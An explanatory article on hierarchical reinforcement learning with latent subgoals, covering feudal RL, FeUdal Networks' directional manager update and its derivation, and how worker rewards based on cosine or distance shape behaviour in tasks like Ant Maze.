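# Directional goals in hierarchical reinforcement learning with latent subgoals

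## What are managers, workers and latent subgoals?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent's decisions between levels that work at different speeds. In the two-level designs treated here, a manager issues a subgoal every few steps, and a worker chooses the individual actions and receives its own reward for carrying out the subgoal. The subgoal is a vector, a short list of numbers, in a space that the agent learns rather than one a programmer designed. Much of these agents' unusual behavior, including the odd ways they fail, comes from using a learned space.

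### A four-legged robot in a maze

The running example is a standard test problem in which a simulated robot called the ant must walk through a maze to a target location. The ant has a torso, four legs and eight motorised hinges.

The state, written $x$, is the agent's situation at one moment. In the Farama Foundation's version of the *Ant* robot, the agent receives 105 numbers at every step. In a maze, it also needs to know its position.

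An action, $a$, is one choice made in a state. In the Farama Foundation's *Ant Maze*, an action is a set of eight torques, one per hinge, each between −1 and 1. The ant takes 20 actions a second, so half a minute of walking takes 600 actions.

The reward, $r$, is a number that the environment returns after each action. The task reward is the reward for the task the designer wants done. In the Farama Foundation's *Ant Maze* datasets, it is 1 when the ant reaches the target and 0 otherwise.

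The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 received 600 steps ahead adds only about 0.0024 to the return.

A policy, $\pi(a \mid x)$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing it to increase the expected return. In modern agents the policy is usually a neural network. The value function $V(x)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $x$ if it follows its current policy. It is high just outside the target and low at the back of a dead end. The advantage, $A_t = R_t - V(x_t)$, is the actual return minus the expected return. Suppose the ant is at a junction with a value of 0.3, turns left, and ends up with a return of 0.5. The advantage is +0.2, so training makes the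 left turn more likely.

### Why one policy struggles

An untrained ant moves at random and almost never reaches the target. Without a success, its returns are all zero and its advantages are about zero, so it has nothing to learn from, which is known as the exploration problem. When the ant does reach the target by chance, it gets a single reward of 1 after several hundred sets of torques. The algorithm then faces the credit assignment problem of working out which of those torques mattered.

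*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) points out that even an agent with perfect value estimates must learn a policy that maps states to the best actions, and that this mapping can grow more complicated as the task gets longer. The paper splits the policy into a high level that outputs a subgoal and a low level that outputs actions given that subgoal, because each level is often much simpler than the whole policy. It relies on earlier work for this point and does not test it in isolation.

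If the manager in the ant example issues a subgoal every 10 steps, an interval called the horizon, $c$, it makes 60 decisions instead of 600 torque decisions, which greatly shortens the chain for credit assignment. The worker only has to learn ten-step tasks, and it gets its reward for them right away, even if the ant has never found the target. Holding one subgoal for ten steps also moves the ant away from the start, while random torques mostly leave it jittering nearby. An ant that can follow subgoals in one maze also has a head start in the next.

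*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), a survey of the field, notes that individual actions are always enough to express the best possible policy. A hierarchy therefore cannot raise the best achievable performance, and a badly chosen one can lower it. A hierarchy can still help an agent find a decent solution from less experience. Even that benefit is uncertain when the agent has to discover the hierarchy by itself, because discovering it can take more data and computation than solving the task with a single "flat" policy.

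### The feudal scheme

The idea of rewarding the lower level for obeying the one above comes from Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993). They divided a square maze into quarters, divided each quarter into quarters, and so on, with a manager for every block at every level. A manager at a middle level has five commands: go north, south, east or west into the next block, or search for the goal inside the current one. The command becomes part of the state for the level below, which picks its own command, until the bottom level moves one square.

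The system follows two rules. Under the rule of reward hiding, a manager rewards the level below only for following its command. If the command is "east", a sub-manager that goes south gets no reward, even if it happens to achieve what its manager wanted. One that goes east is rewarded even if the command was a bad one. Lower levels can then become competent at small tasks before the system has ever found the goal. In the modern terms used by *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the whole field, only the top manager sees the reward from the environment.

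The other rule is information hiding. A higher level has no access to how the level below carried out a command, and the lower level has no access to the task its manager is working on. Each manager receives only as much detail about the state as its commands require, though it also needs to be told when a command is complete and what the cost was.

A manager updated its estimates only when the levels below had done what it ordered. Otherwise, it would have credited a command for something that happened even though the levels below had not followed it. This detail is less famous, but it matters a good deal for later systems.

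Dayan and Hinton tested the scheme on a 32 by 32 maze against ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each state. The feudal system was slower at first, because it wasted many moves on impossible commands and on searching in the wrong place, but it later learned much faster. The same pattern appeared when they moved the goal. The feudal system had also learned moves it had no current use for, such as crossing efficiently between two quarters that were not on the way to the goal. They warned that they had made little effort to tune the learning parameters, so the curves are mainly illustrative.

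Dayan and Hinton also acknowledged the scheme's weaknesses. It needs a sensible division of the state space, which in their work came from the designers. Every sub-manager has to learn to carry out every command it might receive, including useless ones. Most seriously, a manager's coarse view of the state can omit details that affect what happens next. If its input shows only which quarter of the maze the agent is in, and a barrier runs through that quarter, "east" may work from one side and fail from the other, and the manager cannot distinguish the two cases. They thought this could make some problems insoluble.

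Later systems do not follow every rule of this scheme. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) adapts it to neural networks and a learned space, but the worker still receives the task reward as well as a reward for following the manager's goals.

### Options, and how they collapse

The other main way to build a hierarchy uses options instead of commands. An option consists of a set of states where it may start, a policy, and a termination function that gives the probability of stopping in each state. An upper policy picks an option, lets it run until it stops, and picks again. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how to train the options and the upper policy together on the task reward, without subgoals. But options trained this way tend to degenerate. According to Vezhnevets and colleagues,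 either one option takes over the whole task or the upper policy switches options at every step. The training rule encourages switching because it raises the chance of stopping wherever the current option is worth less than the state as a whole. If the agent values a state by its best option, no option can be worth more than the state, so the rule never lowers the chance of stopping. Bacon and colleagues saw their options get shorter over time and added a margin of 0.01 in favour of continuing. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) uses a similar term, the deliberation cost, which sets how much better a new option must be before it replaces the current one.

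An agent can have a hierarchy of options, and even benefit from it, without doing anything over longer stretches of time. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) removed extended behaviour by forcing every option to stop after one step in a small four-room grid world. Going from one option to eight still cut the expected number of steps to the goal from 963 to about 123. With learned termination, the number fell from 963 to 117, and the paired difference between the two versions was indistinguishable from zero. They argue that the extra options serve as backups, since the chance that all of them are stuck on a bad action in the same state fell from 59% to 4%. The evidence is clearest in the grid world, and their neural-network versions did not show consistently whether learned termination helps.

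The feudal design addresses the problem by giving the lower level an explicit goal. A worker rewarded for going one way under one subgoal and the opposite way under another cannot satisfy both with a single behaviour.

### Encoder and latent state

Dayan and Hinton could give compass commands because a grid has compass directions. The ant's raw state is much less suited to such commands. Two snapshots of the ant on the same spot but at different points in its stride differ in many numbers, while two taken metres apart at the same point in its stride may differ in little except position. A command to move in a given direction in raw state space would therefore mostly specify changes to the legs.

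A designer can avoid this problem by choosing the two position coordinates by hand, but that requires knowledge of the task and doesn't work when the state is a camera image. The alternative is to learn an encoder, a function $\phi$ that maps the state $x$ to a vector $z = \phi(x)$, usually with far fewer numbers. The vector $z$ is called the latent state, and a latent subgoal is a subgoal expressed in this latent space. A good encoder for the ant would map nearby places to nearby points and ignore the legs, but training is not guaranteed to produce one. The axes of $z$ need not be east and north, and a straight line between two latent states may correspond to a path through a wall.

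### Three things a subgoal can mean

The manager's subgoal, $g$, is a vector in this latent space, but the vector alone does not specify what the worker should do. For example, in a two-dimensional latent space, the worker could interpret $g = (3, 4)$ in three ways, and where the ant should go depends on the interpretation.

| Kind of subgoal | Reading of $g = (3, 4)$ | Starting from $z = (2, 1)$ | Starting from $z = (6, 4)$ |
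|---|---|---|---|
| Directional | Move this way, any distance | Anywhere along the line through (5, 5) | Anywhere along the line through (9, 8) |
| Displacement | Move this way and this far | End at (5, 5) | End at (9, 8) |
| Target-state | Go to this point | End at (3, 4) | End at (3, 4) |

The length of the vector doesn't matter for a directional goal, so designers often scale it to length 1, which here gives (0.6, 0.8). The natural score is the cosine similarity between the subgoal and the actual movement, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. From (2, 1), a move to (2.6, 1.8) scores 1, and so does a move five times as long, to (5, 5). A move to (6, −2) is at right angles to the subgoal and scores 0.

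Under a displacement goal, the small move to (2.6, 1.8) covers only one of the five units. A target-state goal specifies the same endpoint wherever the worker starts. To reach it, the worker must move by (1, 3) from (2, 1), but by (−3, 0) from (6, 4), which is straight left in the table's coordinates.

The literature often calls directions, displacements and target states all "goals", which makes papers easy to misread. FeUdal Networks uses directions as goals and calls target states "absolute" goals. HIRO, a 2018 algorithm, uses displacements, and the survey by Klissarov and colleagues writes both directions and displacements as a goal vector with the same symbol. Even Dayan and Hinton's "south" command is closer to a displacement than to a direction, because the agent completes it by entering the next block.

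### Four parts that have to agree

The ant can make progress only if the encoder, the manager, the intrinsic reward (the worker's reward for following the subgoal) and the worker all work together. If the encoder gives the same $z$ to places on both sides of a wall, no subgoal can specify the correct side. The manager has to choose vectors that lead towards the task reward and that the worker can carry out within $c$ steps. The intrinsic reward has to measure what the manager's vector means. If the manager has learned to output displacements, a cosine score will work poorly because it ignores how far the ant moves. The worker has to produce torques that result in the intended movement.

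These parts generally learn at the same time, so the effect of a given subgoal keeps changing. For example, once an ant has learned to walk properly, the same subgoal makes it walk much farther than before, and the manager's stored experience with that subgoal is out of date.

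## How does a manager learn which direction to set?

In FeUdal Networks (FuN), which Vezhnevets and colleagues presented in 2017, the manager outputs a direction in latent space. Training turns that direction towards movements that led to a better return than expected, and away from movements that led to a worse one. *HERAKLES* (2025), a paper on agents built around language models, still used FuN as a baseline, with the same horizon of 10 steps.

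FuN played video games, which have a finite list of actions such as "left" or "jump". Controlling the ant's eight continuous torques would require a different final layer in the worker, but the manager would work the same way.

### From the screen to a goal

At every step, the game's screen $x_t$ passes through a perceptual network that the manager and worker share. It has two convolutional layers, which detect small patterns anywhere in an image, and then a layer of 256 units. The manager passes the resulting features, $y_t$, through one more layer to get its latent state $z_t$. Together these stages make up the encoder, so $z_t = \phi(x_t)$. (The original paper uses different symbols: $s$ for the latent state, $z$ for the shared features and $\phi$ for a projection that appears below as $W$.)

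The manager then feeds $z_t$ into a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The network outputs a vector $\hat g_t$ with as many numbers as $z_t$, and the manager divides it by its own length:

$$g_t = \frac{\hat g_t}{\lVert \hat g_t \rVert}$$

Every goal has length 1, so it can only express a direction. The encoder's last layer replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent state has no negative entries, but a goal can have them because it describes a change from one latent state to another. With a small fixed probability, the manager issues a random goal instead of its chosen one, which makes the agent try directions it would not otherwise take.

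The manager's recurrent network is a variant of the LSTM (long short-term memory), a common design with gates that control what the memory keeps. This variant, which Vezhnevets and colleagues call a dilated LSTM, splits the memory into ten groups that share the same weights and take turns updating, each once every ten steps. The network pools its last ten outputs, so the goal can change at every step even though each group changes slowly. Training traces errors back through 400 steps of play, but each group updates only 40 times in that stretch, which makes it easier for the manager to learn from events far in the past.

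The horizon $c$ is also 10 in these experiments. The agent repeats each chosen action for four frames, so each goal covers 40 frames. FuN's manager issues a new goal at every step, so the ten-step horizons overlap, whereas the manager in the ant example waits ten steps between goals.

### From a goal to an action

The worker does not receive $g_t$ directly. FuN first adds up the recent goals and then compresses the sum into 16 numbers with a learned matrix $W$:

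$$w_t = W \sum_{i=t-c}^{t} g_i$$

At each step, one goal enters the sum and one leaves, so the worker's instructions change smoothly. As printed, the formula adds $c+1$ goals, while the version in *HERAKLES* adds $c$.

Meanwhile, the worker feeds the shared features $y_t$ into its own, ordinary LSTM, which outputs a matrix $U_t$ with one row of 16 numbers for each action. Multiplying this matrix by $w_t$ gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

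$$\pi_t = \mathrm{softmax}(U_t w_t)$$

The worker's view of the screen sets the rows, and the manager's goals determine which rows get the highest scores. For example, suppose the rows had two numbers instead of 16: (2, 0) for left, (0, 2) for up and (−2, 0) for right. If $w_t = (1, 0)$, the scores are 2, 0 and −2, and the worker goes left about 87% of the time. If $w_t = (0, 1)$, the scores are 0, 2 and 0, and it goes up about 79% of the time.

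The matrix $W$ is applied without a bias, which is a constant added to a layer's output whatever the input. With a bias, training could shrink $W$ to zero and keep the constant. The worker would then receive the same $w_t$ at every step and behave like a flat agent with no manager. Without a bias, shrinking $W$ to zero would also make $w_t$ zero, so every action would get a score of zero and the worker could only choose at random.

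Vezhnevets and colleagues say this ensures that the goal always influences the policy. That is true in the narrow sense that the worker cannot do without the goals, but it could still learn to ignore how they vary. $W$ compresses a much longer vector into 16 numbers, so many changes to the goal have no effect on $w_t$. If one component of the goal hardly changes during a game, $W$ can also select that component and give the worker a near-constant input.

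### The manager's update

The training rule for the manager is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A^M_t \, \nabla_\theta \cos\big(z_{t+c} - z_t,\; g_t(\theta)\big)$$

$\theta$ is the manager's weights, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of change in those weights that raises the cosine fastest. The vector $z_{t+c} - z_t$ is the latent movement over the $c$ steps after the manager issued the goal. The advantage, $A^M_t = R_t - V^M(x_t)$, subtracts the manager's own value estimate from the return.

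The manager can also have its own discount factor. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards, Vezhnevets and colleagues used 0.99 for the worker and 0.999 for the manager. A reward 600 steps ahead therefore keeps about 55% of its value for the manager but almost none for the worker.

Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and the goal is $g = (1, 0)$. The agent actually moves 60 degrees away from the goal, in the direction $u = (0.5, 0.866)$. For a goal of length 1, the gradient of the cosine with respect to the goal is the part of $u$ at right angles to it:

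$$u - (u \cdot g)\,g = (0.5,\ 0.866) - 0.5\,(1,\ 0) = (0,\ 0.866)$$

If the advantage is +2, the push on the goal is (0, 1.73). With a step size of 0.1, the goal becomes (1, 0.173). The angle between the goal and the movement falls from 60 to about 50 degrees, and the cosine rises from 0.5 to 0.64. If the advantage is −2, the goal becomes (1, −0.173), the angle grows to about 70 degrees, and the cosine falls to 0.34. In the real system, training changes the network's weights rather than the goal itself, so the goals in similar states also turn.

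The size of the push depends on the angle:

| Angle between movement and goal | Cosine | Push if advantage is +2 | Push if advantage is −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | None | None |
| 60° | 0.5 | 1.73 towards the movement | 1.73 away from it |
| 90° | 0 | 2 towards the movement | 2 away from it |
| 120° | −0.5 | 1.73 towards the movement | 1.73 away from it |
| 180° | −1 | None | None |

In the first row, the manager learns nothing from the movement, even though the worker follows the goal perfectly and the result is terrible. The cosine is already at its peak, so turning the goal slightly barely changes it. The manager learns only from movements that miss the goal by some angle, by comparing the ones that turned out well with the ones that turned out badly.

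A more conventional rule would treat the goal as the manager's action. The manager would draw goals at random around an average, and training would make a goal more likely if a good return followed it. Suppose the manager issues "east", but the ant wanders north and finds the target. The conventional rule would reinforce "east" because the manager issued it, while FuN's rule would turn the goal north, the way the ant actually moved. Vezhnevets and colleagues also tried the conventional rule, and it scored worse.

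Klissarov and colleagues call FuN's rule the "directional policy gradient" and write the advantage as the value of the goal minus the value of the state. The return $R_t$ in FuN's original version is a single noisy sample of the goal's value.

### Why the manager gets no gradient from the worker

Every part of FuN is differentiable, so its designers could have trained the manager through the worker. The algorithm would calculate how each number in the goal affected the probabilities of the chosen actions, and adjust the goal to favour the actions that led to higher reward.

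Vezhnevets and colleagues rejected passing the worker's gradients to the manager because the goals would lose their meaning. The vector $g_t$ would become another hidden layer that could encode anything useful to the worker. For example, (0.6, 0.8) might come to mean "jump", even if jumping moved the latent state in a different direction. A worker rewarded for moving along (0.6, 0.8) would then receive conflicting training signals. So FuN blocks the gradient at the goal. The worker's gradients train $U_t$ and $W$, and the manager learns from its own rule and the task reward.

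Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that blocking the worker's gradient also leaves the manager without direct feedback on whether the worker can carry out a goal. Their method, CHER, adds the worker's expected intrinsic return to the manager's objective, with a weight between 0.005 and 0.02, and passes the gradient of that term back through the goal. The goals can still keep their meaning, because the gradient reflects how well the worker carries them out under a fixed definition of success. They reported better results than earlier hierarchical methods on tasks that included walking robots and traffic control. However, CHER does not use FuN's update, so these results do not show whether FuN would benefit from the same change.

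In FuN, Vezhnevets and colleagues also block the gradient through the movement $z_{t+c} - z_t$ inside the cosine, treating it as a fixed vector. Both $z_t$ and $z_{t+c}$ come from the encoder, which is also learning. Without the block, training could raise the cosine either by turning the goal towards the movement or by changing the encoder until the movement lined up with the goal. The second would be useless, because the manager could output the same goal forever while the encoder rearranged the latent space so that good stretches of play pointed along the goal and bad stretches pointed against it.

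The encoder can still learn through the goal $g_t$, which the manager computes from $z_t$, and perhaps through the value estimate too. The paper does not describe these routes explicitly.

### Deriving the rule from the policy gradient

So far, the rule is just a sensible heuristic. Vezhnevets and colleagues also derive it from the policy gradient theorem, a standard result about how to increase the expected return $J$ of a policy:

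$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t)\big]$$

In words, training raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to its advantage.

The derivation begins by treating everything the worker does over $c$ steps as a single jump. Given a latent state $z_t$ and a goal $g_t$, the worker ends up in $z_{t+c}$ with some probability $p(z_{t+c} \mid z_t, g_t)$. Since the manager chooses the goal, this is also a distribution over endpoints that depends on the manager's weights. Vezhnevets and colleagues call it the transition policy. The manager in effect "picks" an endpoint, and the environment always takes the agent there. The policy gradient theorem then applies with endpoints in place of actions:

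$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R_t - V(z_t)) \, \nabla_\theta \log p(z_{t+c} \mid z_t, g_t(\theta))\big]$$

The formula no longer contains the individual actions. But to use it, we need to know how $p$ depends on the goal, and that depends on the worker. FuN assumes that the direction of movement follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution centred on the goal, rather than learning this relationship.

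This distribution is roughly a bell curve wrapped around a sphere. If $u$ is the direction of movement, scaled to length 1, its density is

$$p(u \mid g) = C_d(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, g \cdot u}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\kappa$ is the concentration, which sets how tightly the movements cluster around the goal. Augenstein (2019), in *Feudal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, compares the distribution to a compass. At $\kappa = 0$ every direction is equally likely, so the goal tells us nothing about where the agent will go. As $\kappa$ grows, the agent becomes almost certain to move in the goal's direction.

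The factor $C_d(\kappa)$ is a normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It does not depend on $g$, because turning the goal rotates the whole distribution without changing its shape. Both $g$ and $u$ have length 1, so $g \cdot u$ is simply the cosine between them. Taking logs gives

$$\log p = \log C_d(\kappa) + \kappa \cos(z_{t+c} - z_t,\ g_t)$$

The first term is constant as the manager's weights change, so its gradient is zero:

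$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \kappa \, \nabla_\theta \cos(z_{t+c} - z_t,\ g_t)$$

Putting this into the policy gradient gives FuN's rule multiplied by $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is the same everywhere, it only rescales the step, as a learning rate does. Vezhnevets and colleagues leave it out, which is the same as setting it to 1.

We shouldn't take $\kappa = 1$ literally. In two dimensions, it means the worker's movements have an average cosine of about 0.45 with the goal. In 256 dimensions, the average would be about 0.004, barely distinguishable from random movement. The derivation depends on the shape of the distribution, not on this particular concentration.

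For FuN's manager update to match the true policy gradient, the distance the agent covers in a given direction must also not depend on the goal, or the log-probability would have another term. The concentration must also be the same in every state. If the worker follows goals reliably in open ground but poorly near walls, the true policy gradient gives more weight to what happens in open ground, while FuN weights both equally.

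The derivation also assumes that one goal governs each ten-step movement, but FuN's worker acts on a sum of eleven goals that changes at every step. With $c = 10$, twenty goals affect the ten actions that produce the movement $z_{t+c} - z_t$, yet the update compares that movement with $g_t$ alone. This matters little if the goals change slowly, but it could matter a lot if the manager changes direction halfway through the movement.

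### What if the worker doesn't obey?

The biggest assumption is that the worker's movements centre on the goal. Early in training they don't, because the worker has not yet learned what the goals mean. Kreidieh and colleagues describe how, for managers in general, a bad result then does not show whether the manager chose a bad goal or the worker failed to carry out a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this as one of the two credit assignment problems of manager-worker systems, along with the usual problem of assigning credit across time.

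FuN drops Dayan and Hinton's rule that a manager learns only from commands the level below has carried out, so at first its manager learns from wherever the worker happened to go.

This can give the manager a head start. If an untrained ant moves at random and gets a better return when it drifts north, FuN's rule turns the goal north, even though the goal didn't cause the drift. The manager is then already giving a useful command by the time the worker can follow it. The manager would learn nothing on average from the conventional rule here, because the goals don't yet affect the return.

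However, the manager can only learn about directions in which the worker has moved. If the untrained ant always topples to the left, the manager gets no evidence about going right. The occasional random goals help little at this stage, since the worker cannot follow them either. The manager may also settle on a direction that the ant once took by accident and cannot repeat when told to.

A worker that responds to goals but gets them wrong creates a different problem. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the worker always moves at an angle $\beta$ from the goal, plus a small random error $\varepsilon$ with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. Suppose too that the return rises by $b$ for every radian that the movement turns. The advantage is then about $b\varepsilon$, and the average push on the goal's angle is

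$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\varepsilon \sin(\beta + \varepsilon)\big] \approx b\,\sigma^2 \cos\beta$$

The correct push has the same sign as $b$, because turning the goal turns the movement by the same amount. If the worker is accurate on average, $\cos\beta = 1$ and the manager learns in the right direction. If the worker is consistently off by 60 degrees, the push is half as strong but still has the correct sign. Beyond 90 degrees, the sign flips and the manager turns away from the better return. The conventional rule would still work in that case, because it depends only on which commands lead to good returns.

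By the same formula, the manager's gradient shrinks as the worker improves, because the worker's random errors get smaller and so does $\sigma^2$. In two dimensions, $\sigma^2$ is about $1/\kappa$ for a precise worker, so the factor of $\kappa$ that FuN leaves out would cancel this effect. Without that factor, a more precise worker slows the manager's learning. FuN's optimiser, RMSProp, probably offsets some of the slowdown, because it enlarges steps when recent gradients have been small.

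### Does training make the assumption true?

Vezhnevets and colleagues reply that the assumption should become more accurate as the worker improves. The worker gets an intrinsic reward based on the cosine between its movements and its goals, so it learns to move in the directions the manager sets. Its movements should then cluster around the goal, as the derivation requires.

Nachum, Lee and colleagues described in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) how a changing worker makes the manager's problem unstable. According to *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a further advantage of FuN's approach is that it softens this problem by replacing what the worker actually does with an assumption about what it will do. If a movement north led to a good return, it remains evidence for "north", however poorly the worker performed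 at the time. This is an interpretation of FuN's design, not an experimental result.

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) makes a similar assumption with target-state goals. Its algorithm, HAC, replaces the manager's proposed subgoal with a "hindsight action" based on what the worker achieved, so the manager learns as if the worker were already optimal. The paper argues that a manager that judges subgoals by the current worker's performance may learn nothing meaningful until the worker has finished learning.

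The reply makes the assumption plausible but leaves several things unproved. The first is whether the worker has enough incentive to follow the goal. FuN's worker maximises the task return plus the intrinsic return times a weight between 0 and 1. It may go against the goal if doing so earns task reward, especially when the weight is low.

Some goals are also impossible to follow. Suppose a pillar stands between the ant and the target, and the goal points straight at the pillar. A well-trained worker goes around it, veering 45 degrees to the left half the time and 45 degrees to the right the other half. Both movements have a cosine of 0.71 with the goal. The distribution of movements has two peaks with nothing between them, whereas a von Mises-Fisher distribution centered on the goal has a single peak in the direction the ant cannot go. More training won't fix this, because the worker is already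 doing as well as it can. If both routes work equally well, the leftward and rightward updates to the goal cancel out, and it keeps pointing at the pillar.

Even where the worker can follow the manager's goals, rewarding it for doing so does not guarantee that it will learn to, or learn quickly enough. The manager keeps changing the goals while the worker is learning to follow them, and the encoder keeps changing what the goals refer to. The derivation does not cover whether training all three together converges.

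Measuring the angle between each goal and the movement that followed could answer part of the question, by showing whether the angles shrink during training and have a single peak. Vezhnevets and colleagues instead compared scores, and showed which game frames the goals point towards and how the worker behaves under a fixed goal. These results suggest that the worker uses the goals, but they don't establish how its movements are distributed around them. Augenstein noted in 2019 that the paper does not directly address whether the assumption is reasonable. Augenstein's own experiment, on balancing a pole on a cart, could not test the assumption either, because it set the worker's goal input by hand.

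### Later uses of the rule

Some later managers do not use FuN's rule. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022) introduced Director, whose manager chooses a discrete code every eight steps. A decoder turns the code into a target in latent space. The manager learns an ordinary policy over these codes from experience generated by a learned model of the environment. It therefore gets credit for the code it chose, as under the conventional rule, and its training does not rely on the assumption that the worker's movements centre on the goal.

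The geometry also appears in models without a worker. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) trains a vision-language model to reason partly in latent vectors scaled to length 1. After a correct answer with a positive advantage, the update pulls the model's average direction towards the vector it sampled, much as FuN pulls a goal towards a movement. The compliance problem doesn't arise, because the model produces the vector itself instead of relying on a worker to achieve it.

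*HyLaR* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the von Mises-Fisher distribution for a similar kind of model, on the grounds that normalisation layers make the model's latent vectors mainly directional. It uses the distribution to measure how closely the current policy's direction matches the previous version's, rather than to draw random vectors.

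## How is a worker rewarded for following a direction?

FuN's manager update assumes that the worker's movements centre on the manager's goals, and the worker's intrinsic reward is meant to make them do so. The reward formula determines what counts as following a direction. It is usually a cosine, a distance or an inner product, and these can rank the same two movements in opposite orders.

Suppose the manager's goal for the ant is the direction (1, 0) in a two-dimensional latent space, or a displacement of (3, 0) in designs where distance matters. The table gives scores for five possible movements. The cosine depends only on the angle between the movement and the goal. The distance is measured from where the ant ends up to where it should be, so smaller is better, and an ant that stands still has a distance of 3. The inner product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, which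 for a goal of (1, 0) gives the progress along the first axis.

| Movement | Cosine with (1, 0) | Distance from (3, 0) | Inner product with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| (−0.1, 0) | −1 | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| (3, 1) | 0.95 | 1 | 3 |
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | 4 | 3 |
| (6, 0) | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The tiny step (0.1, 0) has a higher cosine than (3, 1), even though (3, 1) nearly completes the command and the tiny step barely starts it. (3, 1) is much better by both distance and inner product.

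### FuN's cosine over the last c steps

The intrinsic reward that Vezhnevets and colleagues gave FuN's worker is an average of cosines:

$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\big(z_t - z_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big)$$

Each term compares the latent movement since step $t-i$ with the goal the manager issued at that step. With $c = 10$, the reward is the average of the cosines for movement over the last step, the last two steps, and so on up to the last ten. An action therefore affects the worker's reward for the next ten steps.

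The formula matches the von Mises-Fisher assumption behind the manager's update, so a worker that raises the cosine makes its movements more likely under the manager's model. Both that model and the reward depend only on the direction of movement, not the distance.

Averaging over several intervals makes the reward less sensitive to a wobbly gait. Suppose the goal stays at (1, 0) and the ant zigzags, moving alternately by (1, 1) and (1, −1). A reward based on single steps would always be 0.71. Over two steps, the sideways movements cancel and the cosine is 1. FuN's average over ten intervals is 0.96.

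The longer intervals also prevent an agent from earning reward by moving in short loops. Suppose an agent moves forward one unit per step for nine steps, jumps back nine units on the tenth, and repeats. A reward based on single steps would average 0.8, even though the agent makes no net progress. FuN's average is exactly zero for this loop, if we count an interval with no net movement as zero, because the longer intervals usually include the jump. Loops much longer than the horizon still earn reward. If the agent moves forward for 99 steps and returns in one, it averages 0.89. An ant cannot jump back that far in one step, but a video-game character can when it loses a life and reappears at the start of the level.

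Even with averaging, the reward doesn't depend on how far the ant moves. An ant that moves 0.1 units per step earns the same reward per step as one that moves a full unit. If a wall stands three units ahead, the slow ant may even earn more in total, because it spends 30 steps moving in the right direction and the fast one spends only three. Very small movements also make the reward erratic. A twitch of one leg could change the movement in the table from (0.1, 0) to (−0.1, 0), which flips the cosine from 1 to −1. When the ant stops, the cosine is undefined and the programmer has to pick a value.

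This probably matters less in the video games that FuN played, where pressing "left" moves the character a roughly fixed distance, whereas the worker controlling the ant can apply arbitrarily small torques.

### Distance to a displaced target

HIRO, the 2018 algorithm by Nachum and colleagues, rewards the worker for ending up close to a particular point:

$$r_t = -\lVert z_t + g_t - z_{t+1} \rVert$$

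The goal $g_t$ is a displacement, so $z_t + g_t$ is the target. HIRO has no learned encoder, and here $z$ is simply the robot's own position readings, including its joints. The manager chooses a new goal only every $c$ steps. In between, a fixed rule shortens or turns the goal so that the target stays where it was:

$$g_{t+1} = z_t + g_t - z_{t+1}$$

If the ant starts at (0, 0) with the goal (3, 0) and moves to (1, 0), its reward is −2 and its new goal is (2, 0), so the target is still (3, 0). A displacement goal therefore depends on the ant's position only when the manager issues it, and then works like a target-state goal until the manager issues the next one.

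The worker's reward at each step is the negative of its remaining distance to the target, so the worker does best by arriving early. An ant that takes three unit steps to the target and then stays there receives −2, −1 and then zeros, a total of −3 over ten steps. An ant that moves forward by only 0.1 per step receives a total of −24.5. Overshooting reduces the reward as much as falling short by the same amount, so (6, 0) in the table is no better than standing still.

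Nachum and colleagues tested a version of HIRO that replaces this distance with a cosine and changes nothing else. The scores are for the best policy within 10 million steps, averaged over ten runs. The score is apples collected minus bombs hit on the first task, and the success rate on the other three.

| Task | HIRO with distance reward | HIRO with FuN's cosine reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Gather | 3.02 | 0.85 |
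| Ant Maze | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Ant Push | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Ant Fall | 0.66 | 0.07 |

The gap is large, but the comparison puts the cosine at a disadvantage. HIRO's manager outputs displacements, so it could set a goal of three units or ten in the same direction, and a cosine reward would give the worker no incentive to treat them differently. The experiment is good evidence that the reward has to match the kind of goal, but weaker evidence of how a cosine performs with a manager designed for it. Nachum and colleagues also had to write their own version of FuN's components because the original code was not public.

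Distance is still the standard basis for the worker's reward. Most work on extra rewards in hierarchies concentrates on the lower level and uses the negative distance between the current state and the subgoal, according to *S3* (2026), which itself adds a reward for managers whose subgoals have predictable outcomes. For example, the worker in *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) receives $-\lVert f(x_{t+1}) - g_t \rVert$, where $f$ extracts the parts of the state relevant to the goal, such as the coordinates. Because $g_t$ is already a target state, no rule is needed to update it as the agent moves.

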